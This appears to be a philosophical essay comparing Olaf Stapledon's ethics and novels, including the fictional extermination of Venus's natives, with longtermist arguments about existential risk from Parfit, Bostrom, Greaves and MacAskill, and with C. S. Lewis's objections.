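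Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide the study of existential risk into three waves. They describe the first as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian, and connect the second with longtermism and effective altruism. In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru link eugenics to what they call the TESCREAL bundle, a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism. *Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, is more about money, and lists the technology billionaires who have paid for research on existential risk.

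Parts of this history are easy to confirm. Julian Huxley was a eugenicist. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association five years before he published *Astronomical Waste*. Ćirković published his estimate of lost lives in a journal originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and recommended the subject to "transhumanist studies".

None of this depends on Stapledon. Gleiberman summarises the history in terms of movements and worldviews, as do Beard and Torres, and the easiest links to document run through Huxley, Bostrom and the organisations they belonged to. Stapledon would also fit awkwardly into the critics' histories, since two species in his novel are killed by the people they designed.

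The usual reply is that an argument's ancestry can't settle whether it is sound. Eugenicists also helped to found modern statistics, and nobody rejects a correlation coefficient for that reason. To refute longtermism, a critic has to find a false premise or a bad inference. Still, an argument's ancestry can suggest which premises to re-examine. If longtermists inherited their hopes of space colonies and digital minds from transhumanism, it makes sense to ask how much of their argument holds without those hopes.

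Greaves and MacAskill use as a benchmark the estimate that $100 spent on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 lives. If humanity stays on Earth and never creates digital minds, they estimate that $100 spent on preventing pandemics saves about 0.02 future lives, slightly fewer than bednets, while $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving a hundred lives. So the argument can hold without the transhumanist future, but it then depends heavily on the AI estimate, for which they admit they have no hard quantitative evidence.

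## Did Stapledon value the far future for the same reasons as longtermists?

Stapledon and the longtermists agree that humanity is very young and could lose nearly everything it might become, but they disagree about why that loss would be so bad.

Longtermists argue that the future may be vast, that future lives count as much as present ones, and that people alive today can change how the future goes, above all by preventing extinction. Stapledon accepted most of this, at least by the end of his life. But he didn't think anyone could measure a future's value by counting the lives in it.

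### Parfit's comparison and Bostrom's sum

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the smaller war, but he saw a much bigger one between the two wars. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the survivors of the smaller war could still have almost all of human history ahead of them.

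*Last and First Men* contains an even more extreme case. Only one ship's company survives the Patagonian explosion, and all seventeen later species descend from it. If the ship had sunk, the death toll would hardly have changed, but the events of the book's last eleven chapters couldn't have happened.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom quotes Parfit and puts numbers on the comparison. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it happens or whether the person already exists. He then calculates an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The table gives his calculation for a billion years and the same calculation for Stapledon's two billion.

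| | Bostrom | Stapledon's timescale |
|---|---|---|
| People alive at any time | 10^9 | 10^9 |
| Years the species lasts | 10^9 | 2 × 10^9 |
| Total years of life | 10^18 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Lives of a hundred years each | 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Cut in extinction risk (a millionth of a percentage point) | 10^-8 | 10^-8 |
| Expected lives saved | 10^8 | 2 × 10^8 |

So a tiny cut in the risk is worth a hundred million lives in Bostrom's case and two hundred million in Stapledon's. Bostrom considers his figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. When he includes those minds, he gets at least 10^52 lives.

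The second column borrows only Stapledon's timescale, and the rest of his story is hard to fit into the calculation. The population falls to the people aboard a single ship after the Patagonian explosion and reaches a trillion on Neptune. For some three hundred million years, humanity's descendants on Neptune are animals, and it isn't obvious whether they should count.

Long lives are also a problem for valuing populations by the number of lives. Ten billion Fifth Men who each live three thousand years need only about 3.3 million births a year to maintain their population, while Bostrom's billion people need ten million. Counting lives therefore makes the Fifth Men at their height worth a third as much as Bostrom's ordinary population, though counting years of life makes them worth ten times as much. Bostrom could fairly easily solve this by counting good years instead, since he only compares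 lives of the same length and quality.

A harder problem to fix is that the sum would stay the same if the eighteen species came in a different order or never learned about one another. For Stapledon, either change would ruin the story, and his earlier philosophical work explains why.

### Good as the fulfilment of capacities

In *A Modern Theory of Ethics*, published the year before the novel, Stapledon (1929) argued that "good" means the fulfilment of some active thing's capacities, and that the ideal is the greatest possible fulfilment of the capacities of the whole universe. He thought an amoeba's fulfilment is good in itself, but a human being can do much more, so the amoeba has to give way when the two conflict. The highest capacities he knew of were mental ones, such as understanding the world as it really is and caring about it for its own sake.

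On this view, a society can have too many people or too few. Stapledon wanted "just so many individuals, neither more nor less" as it would take to perfect human culture. He thought that everyone who already exists has a claim to fulfilment, even if there are too many people, but that the needs of society, and ultimately of the universe, determine who else ought to exist. Bostrom's assumptions imply that an extra good life always adds value, whoever lives it, whereas Stapledon would first ask what that person could contribute.

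Stapledon did think that value could be added up across people to some extent. He imagined two men, Brown and Jones, who independently make the same discovery. Society gains nothing from the second discovery, but each man has fulfilled a capacity of his own, and to that extent the value doubles. He also thought that people should take possible future beings into account and bring about those who would lead to the fullest development. In his view, a larger population could therefore be better, but its size alone wouldn't make it so.

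Stapledon wrote that the aim was the greatest fulfilment "throughout all time", and he refused either to sacrifice living people to a remote millennium or to ignore the remote future for their sake. This is close to the longtermist view that when something happens doesn't matter in itself. Yet in the same book he remarked that the final fate of humanity seemed less important now that people knew how vast the future was. Longtermists draw the opposite conclusion, that a vast future makes humanity's survival more important because there is more to lose.

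### The commonwealth of worlds

Stapledon sounded much more like a longtermist after the atomic bomb. In *Interplanetary Man?* (1948), his address to the British Interplanetary Society, he said that some twenty thousand human generations had already lived and that the Earth might have room for eighty million more, but that his own might be the last. He saw three possible futures: speedy annihilation, a worldwide totalitarian state that reduces people to robots, or a new kind of society that uses science wisely.

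Stapledon's totalitarian state resembles the outcomes that Bostrom calls permanent stagnation and flawed realisation, in which humanity survives but never achieves what it could have. Both men thought that surviving in this way could be a disaster. Stapledon also clearly stated longtermism's practical claim when he told his audience that what people did "here and now, in this island, in this great city" might decide the future of the solar system.

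A chemist in the audience objected to loose talk about atomic energy destroying the human race, saying that the world's population grew every day by as many people as the Nagasaki bomb had killed or injured. Stapledon replied that using heavy elements was only a beginning, and that people might later release energy from light ones, as the stars do. The United States tested the first hydrogen bomb four years later. Time magazine reported that Stapledon thought humanity "very likely" to destroy itself, though he had said only that this was quite possible.

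He then asked what the planets were for. He told the members that they had better stop paying their subscriptions if the planets were only going to supply more luxury. He compared the desire for power over the solar system to the desire of a boy who throws stones at windows. He thought the right aim was to develop the best human capacities, which he called living for "the spirit". By this he meant trying to see the world truly, feel about it appropriately and act on it creatively. It didn't require belief in God.

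Stapledon thought people could achieve his ideal way of living only together, and he called it "personality-in-community". In his example, John really loves Jane. He knows that she is different from him, doesn't try to impose his will on her, and is changed by knowing her. Stapledon wanted whole societies, and eventually whole planets, to work like that. He suggested that biologists might breed a human species for each world. The breeding for Mars could begin with Tibetans, who were used to cold and thin air, while a human being on Jupiter might need four legs and two or three trunks with fingers. Each species would see the universe in its own way, and all of them would learn from one another in a "commonwealth of worlds".

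In *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man*, Crawford (2012) similarly identifies the purpose of Stapledon's space settlement as greater diversity and intellectual, aesthetic and spiritual development. A million planets of contented people who all thought alike would make Bostrom's total a million times larger, but Stapledon would have seen little point in settling most of them.

The weakest part of the address is his confidence that every sufficiently developed mind in the universe would share this ideal. He called it nonsense to suppose otherwise, because he thought the ideal was implied in the nature of personality. But he seems to be defining a developed mind as one that shares the ideal. His Great Brains, who are brilliant and care about nobody, seem to be a counterexample, although they eventually realise what they lack.

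Stapledon also insisted that survival value was "not itself the test" of a way of life, and longtermists don't usually claim that it is. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* says humanity's first priority should be to survive, because survival leaves people the chance to solve their other problems. Stapledon and longtermists both treat survival as a means to something better, and they disagree mainly about humanity's end.

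### Can a finished history be good?

Stapledon ended his ethics book by describing three moods in which people think about good and evil. In moral zeal, only victory matters, and a universe in which life finally loses is contemptible. In disillusion, nothing much seems to matter except pain. In the mood he called ecstasy, a person sees the world whole and admires it, defeats included, as an audience admires a tragedy. Someone in this state could accept even the failure of mind everywhere in the universe.

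This caused a problem for his theory, because if good means fulfilment, final defeat can't be good. Stapledon suggested that time may not be the whole truth about reality, and that a struggle that fails in time might still belong to something perfect outside it, much as conflict belongs to a successful play. He thought this argument "immensely improbable", and concluded that people should remain strictly agnostic about whether ecstasy reveals anything real. He still thought extinction mattered, but he hoped that a tragic history could be good as a whole, and admitted that he had no evidence for this beyond the feeling itself.

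The ending of *Last and First Men* expresses this hope. In the closing speech, quoted in Christianity Today's *Olaf Stapledon, Neglected Titan* (1976), one of the Last Men tells his dying companions that the stars take no account of man, but that man is at least a kind of music. "It is very good to have been man," he says. *Star Maker* ends more practically, with the traveller waking on his hill in a Europe heading for war and finding that the human struggle seems more urgent after his vision.

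A longtermist can agree that it was good to have been man, since two billion years of mostly worthwhile lives add up to enormous value. But if value simply adds up, another good century would always have increased the total. Stapledon thought an ending could add to the value of what came before it. He takes this idea furthest with the Flying Men, who live for beauty and lose interest in science. One of their sages says that the lovely flame of their race must die, because without death it would be less beautiful. They consider extinction much better than a future on the ground, and the last of them choose it.

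The fliers of Venus are also an awkward case for Bostrom. They remain happy for nearly a hundred million years but never approach full control over nature, so if humanity had stopped there, he would have to call the result permanent stagnation. Many readers would find that label strange, because the fliers' life seems like paradise. On the other hand, if everyone on Venus had followed the fliers into the volcano, the Last Men, who say it was good to have been man, would never have existed.

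Accepting a tragic end need not make people passive. Stapledon wrote that people who have known ecstasy may defend ordinary values even more actively than before, and the Last Men keep scattering their seeds as they die. He and a longtermist would probably support many of the same precautions against nuclear war. It is harder to tell what either should say if humanity could survive only by committing a crime.

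### The killing on Venus

The Fifth Men face that choice when they leave the Earth. The natives of Venus are about the size and shape of a swordfish. They build cities on the sea bed and communicate by snapping their claws, in a language the settlers never learn. They attack the stations that make the settlers' oxygen, and all attempts to negotiate fail.

Stapledon has his narrator describe this as a grave moral problem. Martians once invaded the Earth, presumably convinced of their own superiority, and humanity is now committing a similar crime. The Fifth Men nevertheless find several reasons to go ahead:

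- The Moon seems certain to fall, so they must either move or die.
- The natives' minds seem inferior, although the narrator admits that humans might not recognise superior ones.
- The natives live on radioactive atoms, which are running out, so their species can't last anyway.
- The new oxygen is dissolving into the sea and slowly burning the natives up, so a quick death would be kinder.

The last reason is the worst, because the settlers caused the suffering they claim to be ending. The first is also weaker than it looks, because the natives die partly so that the Fifth Men can stay as they are. The Fifth Men had rejected redesigning human beings for another planet, partly because it would probably mean giving up their own splendid constitution.

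A simple expected-value calculation would probably favour killing the natives, because the settlers' descendants will last more than a billion years and the natives are already running out of food. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. By that definition, a failed migration would be an existential catastrophe but exterminating the natives would not, though their deaths would still count as a loss if their lives had value.

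Stapledon's ethics don't clearly forbid the Fifth Men from exterminating the natives of Venus. He held that a higher being's most essential needs can override even the minimum claims of a lower one, but that the lower being's rights grow stronger the closer the two are in capacity. People may destroy a plague of locusts, but they owe more to a human enemy. The strength of the natives' claims therefore depends on how close they are to the Fifth Men in capacity, which the Fifth Men have to judge without being able to understand the natives' minds.

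Stapledon gave a gentler answer in 1948, when he told the Interplanetary Society that humans should try to see things from the point of view of any natives they met, and co-operate with them for the benefit of both. He hoped humans wouldn't treat a nearly equal race as they had treated "the aborigines". He didn't say what they should do if co-operation failed and only one side could live.

### Lewis's objection

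C. S. Lewis, the Christian scholar and novelist, considered this way of thinking wicked. According to The Space Review, *Last and First Men* "fascinated and horrified" him, and the horror shows in his novel *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938). In it, a physicist called Weston tells the ruling spirit of Mars that humans may take the planet by the right of the higher over the lower. Lewis makes Weston ridiculous as well as wicked. *Moral Thought and Intergalactic Genocide* (2021) describes how Weston begins with threats and trinkets, like a colonist in an adventure story.

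Lewis called his target "scientism", which he defined as "the belief that the supreme moral end is the perpetuation of our own species", as quoted in *H. G. Wells Module Week 3* (2008), a set of course notes. He found this belief in Stapledon as well as in Haldane and Bernard Shaw. In *Perelandra* (1943), the sequel, he called the dream of spreading human life to galaxy after galaxy "the sweet poison of the false infinite", and wrote that such dreamers would welcome the destruction or enslavement of other species.

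Stapledon's defenders can reply that he depicts the killing without simply endorsing it. In his preface he reminds readers that the narrator is not the author, and even the narrator calls the killing murder. Stapledon is also unlikely to have meant to recommend extermination, since he shows guilt over it haunting the Fifth Men, damaging their confidence and contributing to the collapse of their civilisation on Venus.

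This defence is only partial, because the narrator also calls the guilt "unreasoning" and describes another mood in which the killing seems "terrible, but right", and done almost in love. This second mood makes the Fifth Men more spiritually sensitive. He presents the conflict between the two moods as one of despair against courage, which suggests that he prefers the second. That mood is very close to the ecstasy of the ethics book. It looks much worse here because the Fifth Men find beauty in the deaths of creatures they are killing, whereas someone who finds it in his own defeat may be wise.

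Stapledon didn't make the survival of the species the supreme end, as the Flying Men's choice shows, so Lewis was wrong about that. But Lewis was right that Stapledon, like Weston, ranked minds as higher and lower and let the ranking decide who could be sacrificed.

### The same worry about longtermism

Longtermists face a similar objection even if they never rank anyone. Bostrom writes that one might use his calculation to argue that the smallest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. A critic can then ask why the same reduction wouldn't also justify killing a billion people.

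Bostrom says his rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, is "not a principle of absolute validity". He recognises other moral ends and offers the rule as a guide for people choosing how to do good. Greaves and MacAskill are more explicit. They limit their argument about what people ought to do, as opposed to which outcomes are best, to choices with no serious side-constraints, meaning rules such as the one against killing innocent people even for a greater good. Donating to pandemic prevention, for example, doesn't break any such rule.

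In practice, anyone who thinks a massacre will save the future is also probably mistaken. Even the Fifth Men got their forecast wrong, since the Moon's fragments hit the Earth later than they expected.

These answers cover nearly every choice that real people face, but Venus is a harder case. Suppose the Fifth Men were right that they had no other way to survive. A longtermist who keeps the rule against extermination has to accept that they must stay on Earth and die, and that more than a billion years of human history will never happen. One who gives up the rule because so many future lives are at stake reaches Weston's conclusion without needing to believe that humans are the higher species.
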